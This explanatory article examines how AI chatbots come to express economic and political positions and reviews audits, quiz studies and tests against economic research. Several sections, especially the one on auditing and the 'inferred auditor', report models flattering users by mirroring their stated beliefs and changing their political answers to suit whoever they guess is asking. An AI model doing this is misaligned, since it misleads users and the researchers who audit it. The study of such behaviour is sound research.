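# The economic ideology of AI chatbots: where it comes from and whether it changes public opinion

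## How a chatbot comes to express an economic position

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok answer questions about taxes, wages, trade unions and welfare. Their answers can favor one side of a political dispute without containing a false statement. Suppose a user types, "Are unions good for workers?" The chatbot might reply that union members tend to earn more than similar non-union workers, say that unions won protections that people now take for granted, mention membership dues near the end, and close with "on balance, yes." It might instead begin with dues and strikes, spend a paragraph on people who cannot get a job at a unionized firm, and close with "it depends on the worker." Or it might present both cases and give no verdict.

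A chatbot's economic tilt could come from the training text its developer chose, or from the sample answers that people wrote and rated. It could also come from the company's standing instructions, a web page the chatbot just fetched, or something the user mentioned earlier in the conversation, such as a job in human resources.

### Predicting text

Every chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "Labor unions raise", a model might give "wages" a probability of 30%, "costs" 5% and "tulips" almost nothing. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers, so careful researchers ask it several times. Early words also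 affect later ones, so a paragraph that begins "Unions raise costs" is less likely to end in praise.

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. For each token in the training text, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The formula does not measure truth or fairness. A line from a union leaflet and a line from an employers' press release count equally, so each kind of text influences the model according to how often it appears.

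Pre-training, the first and largest stage, applies this procedure to an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public. These models were pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The developers removed duplicates, added a large collection of academic PDFs, and repeated the text they rated as high in quality. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a mixture of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material, in which about 10 trillion tokens are synthetic, or generated by software. A developer who gives more weight to academic papers and less to forum posts may have no political aim, but the choice changes whose sentences about unions the model is trained to predict. Synthetic text can also pass an older model's habits to a newer one.

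Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever document it receives. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Obama, and continuing a web forum thread requires some model of the people arguing in it. They call these simulated speakers personas. Given the opening of a union newsletter, a base model will probably continue in the newsletter's voice, and given the opening of a column by a factory owner, it will probably argue against unions. Asking for a base model's position on unions therefore makes little sense without specifying the text that came before.

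### Turning a base model into an assistant

A developer can turn a base model into a crude chatbot just by formatting the input as a transcript between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model write the Assistant's lines. Post-training then makes that character more useful and predictable. The developer usually starts by collecting conversations that show the desired behavior and training the model further on them, with the same penalty as before. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this step affects how a model responds more than what it can do. If the examples on contested subjects always list two sides, the model learns to list two sides.

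Preference ratings come next. A judge compares answers to the same question and marks the better one. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, the judge may be a person or a small model trained to predict human taste. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers turn the ratings into a score *R* and adjust the chatbot to make this quantity as large as possible:

average *R* − *β* × (distance from the starting model)

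The second term limits how far the chatbot can move from the model it was at the start of this stage, and *β* sets how strong that limit is. A newer method, direct preference optimization, has the same goal but trains on pairs of answers without a separate scoring model.

A rater comparing answers to the union question may choose the pro-union answer because it is clearer or because the rater agrees with it, and the data record only the choice. Developers can also deliberately train for political behavior. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic describes rewarding Claude for responses that reflect chosen traits, including giving different political viewpoints equal depth and rigor. However, reinforcement learning can only reshape responses that the model already attempts.

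All this makes it hard to tell from a finished chatbot where its economic lean came from. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) lists the preferences of human annotators, the composition of the pre-training data and emergent properties of the model as possible sources, and compares a base model with its assistant version to isolate the effect of post-training. The comparison is sensible, but base training can now include assistant-style text. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately mixed instruction data and worked reasoning into a late stage of Olmo 3's base training. Where developers do this, a before-and-after comparison may lead researchers to attribute to web text a lean that the developers introduced.

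### Instructions, web pages and the user

After training, several parties still contribute to the text that the model continues when someone asks about unions. The operator writes the first part, the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users seldom see. Anthropic's *System Prompts* reproduces those for Claude. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, which is no longer the newest model, includes a passage on evenhandedness. Under it, Claude should present a requested argument that unions help workers as the case that defenders would make, and finish with opposing perspectives. Claude can decline to share its own opinion on live political topics or to answer contested questions with a bare yes or no.

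A company can change a chatbot's behavior quickly by rewriting such instructions, with no retraining, as the programmer Lucas Hansen noted in Fortune (2025). Outsiders see only part of what the company wrote. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports that the published text is followed by further blocks on memory, web search and other tools, but the evidence is only suggestive because it comes from Claude's own description of its instructions. It is more certain that Anthropic's published prompts apply to its consumer apps and not to the API, which programmers use to access the model. A researcher who tests Claude through the API may therefore be testing something different from what the public uses.

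Many chatbots also search the web. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access. In a typical search, the model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the software pastes passages from them into the text that the model is continuing. The answer can then draw on a page by a union federation or an employers' lobby. The query "benefits of unions" will bring back different pages from "union wage effect study." Even if the model is unchanged, two users can get different answers in the same week because the search results changed.

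The rest of a chatbot's economic position comes from the user. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) distinguishes prompts that give the model a role ("You are a CFO") from prompts in which users describe themselves ("I am a CFO"). Self-descriptions invite sycophancy, the tendency of models to mirror what a user seems to believe. Custom instructions and memory features carry personal details from one conversation to the next, so this can happen even when users don't describe themselves again. Someone who once mentioned organizing warehouse workers might get a more favorable answer about unions than someone who mentioned managing them.

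### Economic left and right

Calling an answer left-wing requires a scale, and political scientists have a standard one. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, specialists place political parties between 0 (extreme left) and 10 (extreme right). *Chapel Hill Expert Survey 2017 Codebook* (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2018) tells these specialists to place a party on the economic left if it favors active state involvement in the economy. A party belongs on the right if it prefers a smaller state that taxes, spends and regulates less, privatizes more and provides less welfare. Protection for workers also belongs on this axis. *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented party to mark the left end, one that redistributes wealth, protects jobs, regulates business and taxes the rich steeply. Its invented right-wing party favors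 small government and opposes high taxes, and a third party combines a market economy with public investment in education and health.

Experts in different countries read these descriptions in much the same way, though American experts placed the left and center parties further to the left than others did. A defense of public health insurance may sound radical in Ohio and ordinary in Copenhagen, so a claim that a chatbot is "left of center" should specify the country. A few issues also fit the left-right axis badly. Tariffs, for example, are a form of government intervention, but many politicians on the right have championed them.

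Views on abortion, same-sex marriage, and the value of order and tradition belong on a separate scale from economic views. *The European Ideological Space in Voters' Own Words* describes a broad consensus that politics in Western democracies has two dimensions, one economic and one cultural. People can be on the left on one and on the right on the other. The Voter Study Group classed 19% of the American electorate as left on economics and right on immigration, and 8% as the reverse. A chatbot could likewise defend same-sex marriage and argue against a wealth tax. Researchers often give language models a questionnaire called the Political Compass Test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the test's 62 statements yield separate economic and social scores. A study that publishes only one left-right score may be measuring mostly social issues.

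### Why "expressed position" and not "belief"

People might say that a chatbot that keeps praising unions "thinks" unions are good, but whether a language model can think such things is in dispute. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from one influential standard, on which a system has a belief if assuming so predicts its behavior well. The study asks a model for 16 different judgments and decisions about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and checks whether a single hidden number, a degree of belief, accounts for all of them. This method suits questions with a true answer, but "Are unions good for workers?" is only partly a factual question. The answer depends on facts about wages and also on a value judgment about how to weigh a member's raise against an outsider's lost chance of a job.

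It is also unclear whose belief it would be. Smolin and Wilder mention the base model, the model in a particular conversation, and the persona as possible holders. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to talk about the language model's own beliefs but reasonable to talk about the Assistant's, much as we talk about the beliefs of a character in a novel.

The practical objection to the word is that a chatbot's answers depend on how the question is asked. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed that models answered the Political Compass Test differently when they had to pick an option than when they could write freely. Rewording the questions also changed the answers, although *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found such reversals relatively rare in a later set of models. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues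 (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, account for this by varying how they ask. They make a model choose a side, ask it to argue for a given side, raise the issue as a hypothetical, and then pose as a user who must decide. They also look for traces of the chosen side in the model's internal activity, regardless of its answer.

The term "expressed position" avoids most of this trouble. It means the side a model's answers take on an issue in the situation where it was asked, with no claim about what underlies them. A slant is a consistent lean toward one side across many answers. Neither term implies error, since slanted answers may be accurate and balanced answers may give a weak argument more room than it deserves.

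### How large is an effect?

Persuasion studies report results in units that are easy to confuse. In a hypothetical study, 1,000 people discuss unions with a chatbot that leans pro-union, and another 1,000 discuss gardening. All 2,000 then rate the statement "unions are good for workers" from 0 to 100. The union group averages 55 and the gardening group averages 50.

Whether five points is a lot depends on how much people's answers differ to begin with. The standard deviation (SD) measures that spread. When answers form a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If the SD here is 25, the effect is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 SD. If the SD were 10, the same five points would be 0.5 SD.

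A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. With an SD of 25, about 50% of the gardening group and 58% of the union group would score above the midpoint, a difference of 8 percentage points. So 5 points on the scale, 0.2 SD and 8 percentage points can all describe the same shift. Some persuasion studies also use "percentage point" to mean one point on a 0–100 scale, which is a different measure and usually gives a smaller number.

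### Two questions, five kinds of evidence

No single method can show both where chatbots' economic positions come from and whether they change what users think. In an audit, researchers put the same questions to deployed models and score the replies, which can establish what side the models take but not why. A corpus measurement estimates the political leaning of the documents in a training set, which shows what a model could have learned from. To find out whether particular text or ratings cause a lean, researchers need a training experiment, in which they change that text or those ratings and hold everything else fixed.

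In persuasion experiments, researchers randomly assign people to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue a side, which shows how far a chatbot can move opinion when someone intends it to. To test whether ordinary use also changes opinions, researchers can run field experiments that randomly vary people's everyday use of chatbots.

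## Audits of the economic positions chatbots take

In June 2026 the Washington Post put about two dozen political questions to six chatbot models and classified the arguments in their answers as left-leaning or right-leaning. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that the newspaper queried the models through their APIs, without personalization, and limited each answer to 30 words. The results below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

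| Model | Developer | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

Few of the remaining answers leaned right. Claude and Gemini gave both sides in all of theirs, which made up 93% of Gemini's answers on the test. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Grok did so more often than any other model, but it gave only left-leaning arguments more often still. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises its model Arya as conservative, but Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. Developers' choices may explain some of the differences between models. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms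 at the University of Michigan, wants companies to disclose the values they build in.

Only some of the questions were economic. GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, in which the government insures everyone. But the percentages also count answers on the death penalty and transgender rights, so they are overall left-right scores. Grok's answer on transgender rights leaned entirely right, which readers can't see from a single score.

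The 30-word limit doesn't force a one-sided answer to the union question, since Gemini covered both sides almost every time and Claude did so more than half the time. But the limit may exaggerate the differences between models if some need more room than others to cover both sides. Thirty words is about two sentences, so a model that would normally write a paragraph on each side may have to drop one.

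### Scores on the economic axis

A Danish study measured economic positions separately from other values. Before elections, Danish news outlets publish candidate tests, questionnaires that match voters with politicians who gave similar answers. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave statements from two of these tests to models including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. They mapped the answers on one axis for economic left and right and another for libertarian and authoritarian values. All the chatbots landed at the center or to the left of it, near the Social Democrats and a green party called The Alternative, according to the University of Copenhagen's announcement, *Researchers*. The announcement gives no separate economic score, and the overall placement is relative to Danish parties, not American ones.

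The researchers then built fictional voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots to recommend parties to them. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance too often. The Red–Greens are at the far left of Danish economic politics, while Liberal Alliance wants low taxes and a small state. Some models never ranked the Conservatives or Venstre, two established center-right parties, first for any voter. A simple preference for the economic left would not produce this pattern.

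*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) compared a language model's voting advice in Germany with a formula that picks the party closest to each voter's positions, giving more weight to the issues the voter cares about. The model recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, both on the economic left. So a chatbot's own answers to policy questions don't reliably predict which party it will recommend to a voter.

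American researchers mostly use quizzes. In late 2025, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reported how seven chatbots did on the Political Compass Test, which has an economic axis, and on a Pew Research Center quiz, which does not. Most mainstream chatbots that answered remained on the left. Arya was the most conservative of the seven on both economic and social issues. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network, came out liberal on both axes even though it cited almost only conservative outlets. Grok scored further right on the Political Compass than in an earlier test, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal."

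A larger test followed in July 2026. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026) describes how researchers gave 16 leading models a political quiz dozens of times. Fifteen consistently scored on the left, with answers hostile to corporations and skeptical of markets.

However, studies that look at economic topics separately find less agreement between models. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) reports that economic leanings varied among Western models, while Chinese models leaned more strongly toward socialism. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that closed commercial models scored markedly higher on cultural progressivism than models with public weights, and concluded that a single axis is not enough to describe a model's politics. Part of the left lean in overall scores therefore probably reflects cultural positions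 rather than economic ones.

Another approach uses real legislation instead of quiz statements. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on motions from national parliaments, then used the votes to place models and parties on the dimensions of the Chapel Hill survey. The models came out left-leaning or centrist, with a negative bias toward right-conservative parties. A motion has a fixed text and a known list of supporters, so researchers don't have to decide for themselves which answer is left-wing.

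### Unemployment and inequality against inflation and debt

A model can agree that the rich should pay more tax without giving up any other goal. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) used a conjoint experiment to make models trade one goal against another. Such an experiment varies several features of a proposal at once to measure how much each one affects the verdict.

Each prompt assigned the model an office, such as finance minister, and asked it to judge one of five proposals: a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, a trade liberalization, a tax reform or a regulatory reform. Each proposal came with staff economists' forecasts for growth, unemployment, inflation, inequality, public debt, environmental harm and financial stability. Each forecast could be high or low, which makes 2⁷ = 128 combinations per proposal and 640 in total. GPT-4o mini, the main model, rated each combination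 100 times on a scale from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt).

Take two versions of the tax reform that differ in only two forecasts:

- **Bill A:** inequality falls by 2 points on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, and inflation reaches 5%.
- **Bill B:** inequality rises by 2 points, and inflation stays near 2%.

The model never sees the bills side by side. It rates each one in a separate prompt. If A scores higher, the model has put equality ahead of stable prices in that case, but one pair cannot show how much each forecast counted. The full set of combinations can, because high and low inflation each appear equally often with every mix of the other forecasts. Chupilkin estimated the weights with a linear regression:

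score = constant + *b*₁ × (high growth) + *b*₂ × (high inequality) + … + *b*₇ × (high financial risk)

Each bracket equals 1 if the forecast is high and 0 if it is low. For the tax reform, a forecast of high inequality lowered the score by 14.0 points and a forecast of high inflation lowered it by 5.8, so the model should rate Bill A about 8 points above Bill B.

Averaged over all five proposals, high unemployment lowered a proposal's score by 15.9 points, environmental harm by 14.5, inequality by 14.3, financial risk by 12.7, public debt by 9.0 and inflation by 7.1. Debt and inflation together lowered it by 16.1 points, slightly more than unemployment alone. The model gave inflation more than twice as much weight in the interest-rate decision as in the tax reform. When Chupilkin repeated the stimulus scenario with four other models, unemployment had the largest effect in all four, ranging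 from 12 points for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 42 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The result for growth is the least settled. High growth added only 3 points in the first version of the paper, but Chupilkin's December 2025 revision lists it among the models' strong preferences, along with low unemployment and low inequality. In both versions, jobs and equality rank above inflation and debt.

These weights depend on the size of the steps. In the first version, "high" debt meant 90% of GDP compared with less than 60%, and "high" growth meant an extra 2 percentage points compared with an extra 0.5. A bigger step for growth would probably have given it a bigger weight, and there is no natural way to equate a point of inflation with a point on the Gini scale. Chupilkin is fairly careful about the label, writing that "some may call" the pattern left of center. Many conservatives also fear unemployment more than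 debt. All five models tested are now old.

### Splitting money and budgets

Economists at the Federal Reserve looked for preferences in what models do with money. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models play variants of the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum with another player who has no say. Most models favored equal splits. To measure how strongly, the economists used a formula by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

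utility = own payoff − *α* × (how far the other player is ahead) − *β* × (how far the other player is behind)

A player who holds all of a $10 pot and gives away $1 loses that dollar but narrows the gap between the players by $2, which is worth 2*β* dollars to the giver. A player whose *β* is above 0.5 will therefore keep giving until the split is even. The estimates for the models implied a stronger aversion to inequality than people show in similar experiments.

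But this preference for even splits was easy to disturb. When Cook and colleagues masked the social context of the game, the models moved toward taking the larger payoff. In a more complicated task, where a model had to accept or reject a series of job offers, some choices fitted no consistent set of preferences. I would not read much economic ideology into an even split, because a person who shares a restaurant bill equally may still vote against every tax rise.

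In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, six times per country. On average, the models gave pensions and older people 15.3% of the Spanish budget and 14.1% of the German one. European governments spend 40–45% of their social budgets on these. The models gave housing about four times its real share and employment about twice. Claude came closest to actual pension spending, with 25.6% for Spain. GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9%, roughly the share each area would get if the money were divided equally.

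The comparison with real budgets is flawed. The study's reference shares for pensions, health, families, unemployment, disability and housing already add up to between 85% and 102% of social spending. The models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, so they had to reduce some of those shares. The prompt also pushed them away from real budgets by describing Spain's housing crisis and a youth unemployment rate of 28%. Real governments must also pay pensions that people have already earned, an obligation the models did not have.

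Even if the whole gap were real, it would be weak evidence that the models lean left or right. Total spending was fixed, so no model had to choose between a larger and a smaller state. Moving money from pensions to housing and jobs favors the young over the old, and parties on both the left and the right have reasons to want or fear that.

### Who decides what counts as left?

In most audits, either the researchers or the quiz's writers decide which answers are left-wing. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public instead. They collected answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and showed pairs of them to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgments about whether either answer was slanted and in which direction.

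*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that participants saw a left slant in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second largest. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that participants in a later round, which covered models released by late summer 2025, judged Grok the most left-wing.

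The 30 topics included tariffs and school vouchers, but the headline scores average across all of them. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives two of these scores, on a scale where negative means slanted toward the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and participants saw it as slanted toward the Democrats on 27 topics and neutral on three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and participants saw it as slanted toward the Democrats on six topics, toward the Republicans on three and neutral on 21.

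Google's models came out as the least slanted both here and in the Post's test a year later. Americans found DeepSeek's models statistically indistinguishable from neutral in 2025, but the Post later found 70% of DeepSeek's answers one-sided. Both the models and the judge had changed between the two tests.

Hall concedes a weakness of asking the public, which is that an accurate answer can look biased. A chatbot that says tariffs raise prices for consumers may sound like a Democrat today, though Republicans once made the same point. The Decoder similarly objects that some of the positions the Post's test classed as right-leaning conflict with scientific consensus. Scoring models against published economics avoids this problem, but only where research can answer the question. Hall replies that people can agree on the facts about a subject like the death penalty and still disagree about which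 values matter most. Democrats also saw the slant, which suggests the label is more than a partisan reflex, because otherwise they should have found left-leaning answers neutral.

Models don't yet do this sorting well, although using them would be cheaper. Grimmer told Fox Business that the models could not assess bias the way the participants did. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and only 2.0% of far-right content. An audit that uses such a model for scoring could find a left lean that is partly due to the model's errors.

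### Do quiz answers predict anything?

The case against using political quizzes to test language models goes back to a 2024 study by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, which found that answers changed when models could write freely instead of choosing from options such as "agree" and "strongly agree." Users rarely ask chatbots to choose from such options, so if a model's answers change in this way, its quiz score is a poor guide to what users read.

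Forced choice also distorts which models get a score. Brookings repeated its demand for an answer up to five times, and most chatbots answered after one or two reminders. Gemini refused throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused too, and sometimes it picked an option while calling the choice arbitrary. Counting such a pick as a political position seems wrong to me, but dropping these models would limit an audit to the more compliant ones.

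In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. OpenAI objected that the test used the developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That is a fair objection to claims about ordinary users, but it does not explain why two models given the same instructions split almost perfectly by party.

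The Grok result also seems inconsistent with the Post's test four months earlier, in which Grok 4.3 leaned left more often than right. But the two tests used different versions and different tasks. Grok 4.7 searched the web before choosing, and a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of its answers. Recommendations based on such pages may not match the model's answers about taxes.

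Wording affects the direction of the lean less than the early criticism suggested. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) describes a test of eleven models with 30 variations of the prompt. The variations changed the scores significantly, and the Political Compass exaggerated the bias of some models, but models trained as assistants still leaned considerably to the left. In the test of 16 models that Antipov describes, reordering and rewording the questions changed almost nothing. I would trust these quizzes to show which side of the center a mainstream model is on, but not how far it is from the center.

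An audit can be wrong even about which side a single model takes. Arya chose conservative options on almost every question in the Brookings quiz, but half of its short written answers for the Post argued only from the left. An update to the model may explain some of the difference, but Arya was already inconsistent in the Brookings test, where its responses varied on 42.5% of the questions when the researchers repeated them. Training a model to pick conservative options may not be enough to make it write conservative arguments.

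Researchers have responded with tests that look more like ordinary use. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, replaced quiz items with realistic requests for help writing about political issues, and found biases that persisted across models but depended on the issue. Lim and Röttger (2026) extended the approach to 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese, on 60 issues from American and Chinese politics. The Post's test and the American survey also used written answers and found mostly left-leaning models, so the lean is not just a product of multiple-choice questions.

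### The model's guess about who is asking

Models may also adjust their answers to suit whoever they infer is auditing them, a more serious problem that open-ended questions do not remove. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the Political Compass, a Pew typology quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. On the 500 most partisan survey questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans 70–77% of the time.

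Then they added one sentence: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share closer to Democrats fell to 14–43%, and all six models crossed to the Republican side. On the Political Compass, every model except GPT-4o moved to the right of center. When the sentence said "progressive Democrat" instead, the share rose only to 85–93%. The study's main measure was the distance between the model's answers and those of each party's supporters. On that measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

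Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that the models assumed a questioner who gave no political cue was on the left. When they asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of the replies described a researcher, a pollster or an academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic option 75% of the time with no cue, 87% with the progressive cue and 19% with the conservative one. Chupilkin's prompts told the models that they were answering an academic survey.

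A model's explanation of its answer may not describe what produced that answer, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge. Some of the asymmetry may also arise because a model that sides with Democrats on 75% of questions can move only 25 points further in that direction but 75 points in the other. Törnberg and Schimmel do not claim that the baseline lean is an artifact, and in real use, someone who says nothing about politics may well get the left-leaning answer. But the results make it hard to describe a model as having one position across all conversations.

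The three instruments in that experiment yield overall scores, so the results don't show whether economic answers move as easily as cultural ones. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* provides some evidence on this from seven models that answered the Political Compass test as 200,000 invented people. Adding a right-wing authoritarian label to these personas moved every model in the expected direction. A left-libertarian label worked less reliably, and three of the four smallest models moved to the right on economics when it was added.

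## Tests against economic research and economists' opinions

A chatbot that says raising the minimum wage eliminates few jobs may look left-leaning in an audit even if its answer accurately summarizes the research. Researchers need an outside standard to distinguish a slant from a fair reading of the evidence. Two studies from 2026 use such standards. The first scores models against published findings, and the second scores them against the votes of leading economists.

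### What economists know about the minimum wage

Economists describe the effect of a minimum wage on employment with the employment elasticity, the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in the minimum wage. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, or 19%. An elasticity of −0.1 would mean a 1.9% fall in employment among the affected workers, and −0.3 a 5.6% fall. In the textbook model the elasticity is negative, because employers hire less labor when it costs more. But IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of minimum wages* explains that where employers have the power to hold wages down, a minimum wage can sometimes raise employment.

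Before the 1990s, the best evidence suggested that raising the minimum wage led to job losses, according to *The Sequential Nature of Science* (2025). David Card and Alan Krueger then compared New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with neighboring counties in Pennsylvania, which had not, and found no job losses. Later reviews have not settled the question. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) describes a 2009 review of American studies, which found that journals had favored results showing job losses and that little or no effect remained after correcting for this bias. A 2021 review of studies from around the world made a similar correction and still found a small loss. Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, note that economists disagree even about what the research shows.

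A chatbot that says raising the minimum wage causes small job losses, or none, is within the range of expert reviews. Whether to raise it also depends on priorities. Chupilkin's conjoint experiment measured priorities of this kind. It gave the models the forecasts, so their answers could show their priorities but could not be factual errors.

### Predicting the results of published studies

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on questions with published answers. The questions come from a collection that *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) built from 2,595 papers in eight leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini read each paper three times and listed its cause-and-effect findings, and the researchers kept those that appeared in at least two readings. Three other models graded these findings, and the researchers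 dropped the weakest 27%, leaving 10,490. Each finding consists of a cause, an outcome, a description of the setting, and one of four results: an increase, a decrease, no significant effect, or a mixed effect.

To identify politically contested findings, the researchers next asked four language models what result a supporter of government intervention would expect and what a supporter of free markets would expect, without revealing the actual result. Their instructions gave the effect of a minimum wage on employment as an example of a contested question. The models' majority answers for the two sides differed on 1,056 findings, about one in ten.

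Only 878 of the contested findings can be used to test which side a model favors, because the result must match one side's prediction. For example, supporters of intervention might expect a minimum wage to raise employment, while supporters of markets expect it to lower employment. If the study found a decrease, the market side was right. If it found no significant effect, neither side was right and the finding is excluded. The pro-intervention side was right on 507 of the 878 findings and the pro-market side on 371.

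Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications; one accepted 94% of them and the other 98%. This is a fairly weak check because they judged whether each classification was valid instead of producing their own. Language models' classifications of what each camp expects therefore define the two sides in this test.

### The accuracy gap and the error score

For the test itself, each of the 20 models read the setting, the cause and the outcome, and predicted one of the four results. Lee and colleagues summarized the answers with two measures:

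accuracy gap = accuracy where the pro-intervention side was right − accuracy where the pro-market side was right

error score = 100 × (wrong answers that took the pro-intervention side − wrong answers that took the pro-market side) ÷ all wrong answers

A hypothetical model that gets 355 of the 507 pro-intervention findings right (70.0%) and 222 of the 371 pro-market findings right (59.8%) has an accuracy gap of 10.2 percentage points. It makes 152 + 149 = 301 errors. If 110 of them are on the pro-intervention side, 95 are on the pro-market side, and the rest are answers that neither side expected, the error score is 100 × (110 − 95) ÷ 301, or about +5.

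Closed models, which only their developers can run, had an average gap of 8.5 points. Models with public weights had an average gap of 14.2. The gap was positive for 17 of the 20 models. These ten show the range:

| Model | Accuracy, pro-intervention side right | Accuracy, pro-market side right | Gap (pp) | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 | +12.5 |
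| GPT-4o mini | 65.5% | 48.2% | +17.2 | +6.3 |
| Grok 3-mini | 81.1% | 64.4% | +16.6 | +14.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 55.8% | +12.8 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |

The two larger Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash were the exceptions, although the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a typical gap. The gap also varied by subject, averaging 20.2 points in healthcare, 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, and 1.0 in trade, which had only 38 findings.

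### A guesser with no politics

Even a guesser with no ideological bias can produce these gaps. The pro-intervention side was right on 57.7% of the 878 findings. If a program had no information about any individual study and picked the pro-intervention side at that same rate, it would be right on 57.7% of the pro-intervention findings and 42.3% of the pro-market ones, a gap of 15.4 points.

Real models do know something. Suppose a model knows 30% of the answers and guesses the other 70% in the same way:

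- pro-intervention side right: 30 + 0.7 × 57.7 = 70.4%
- pro-market side right: 30 + 0.7 × 42.3 = 59.6%

The 20 models averaged 70.3% and 59.8%. The 30% figure was chosen to fit their overall accuracy, but given that figure, the base rate alone produces the gap of nearly 11 points. Among answers that took either side, the real models took the pro-intervention side 59.5% of the time, only slightly more often than that side was correct.

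None of this proves that the models are neutral. Nobody gave them the base rate, so their tendency to favor intervention must have come from somewhere else. If it came from economics papers, it is a reasonable basis for guessing. But it may have come from political writing that happens to favor intervention to about the same degree, and the average gap can't show which.

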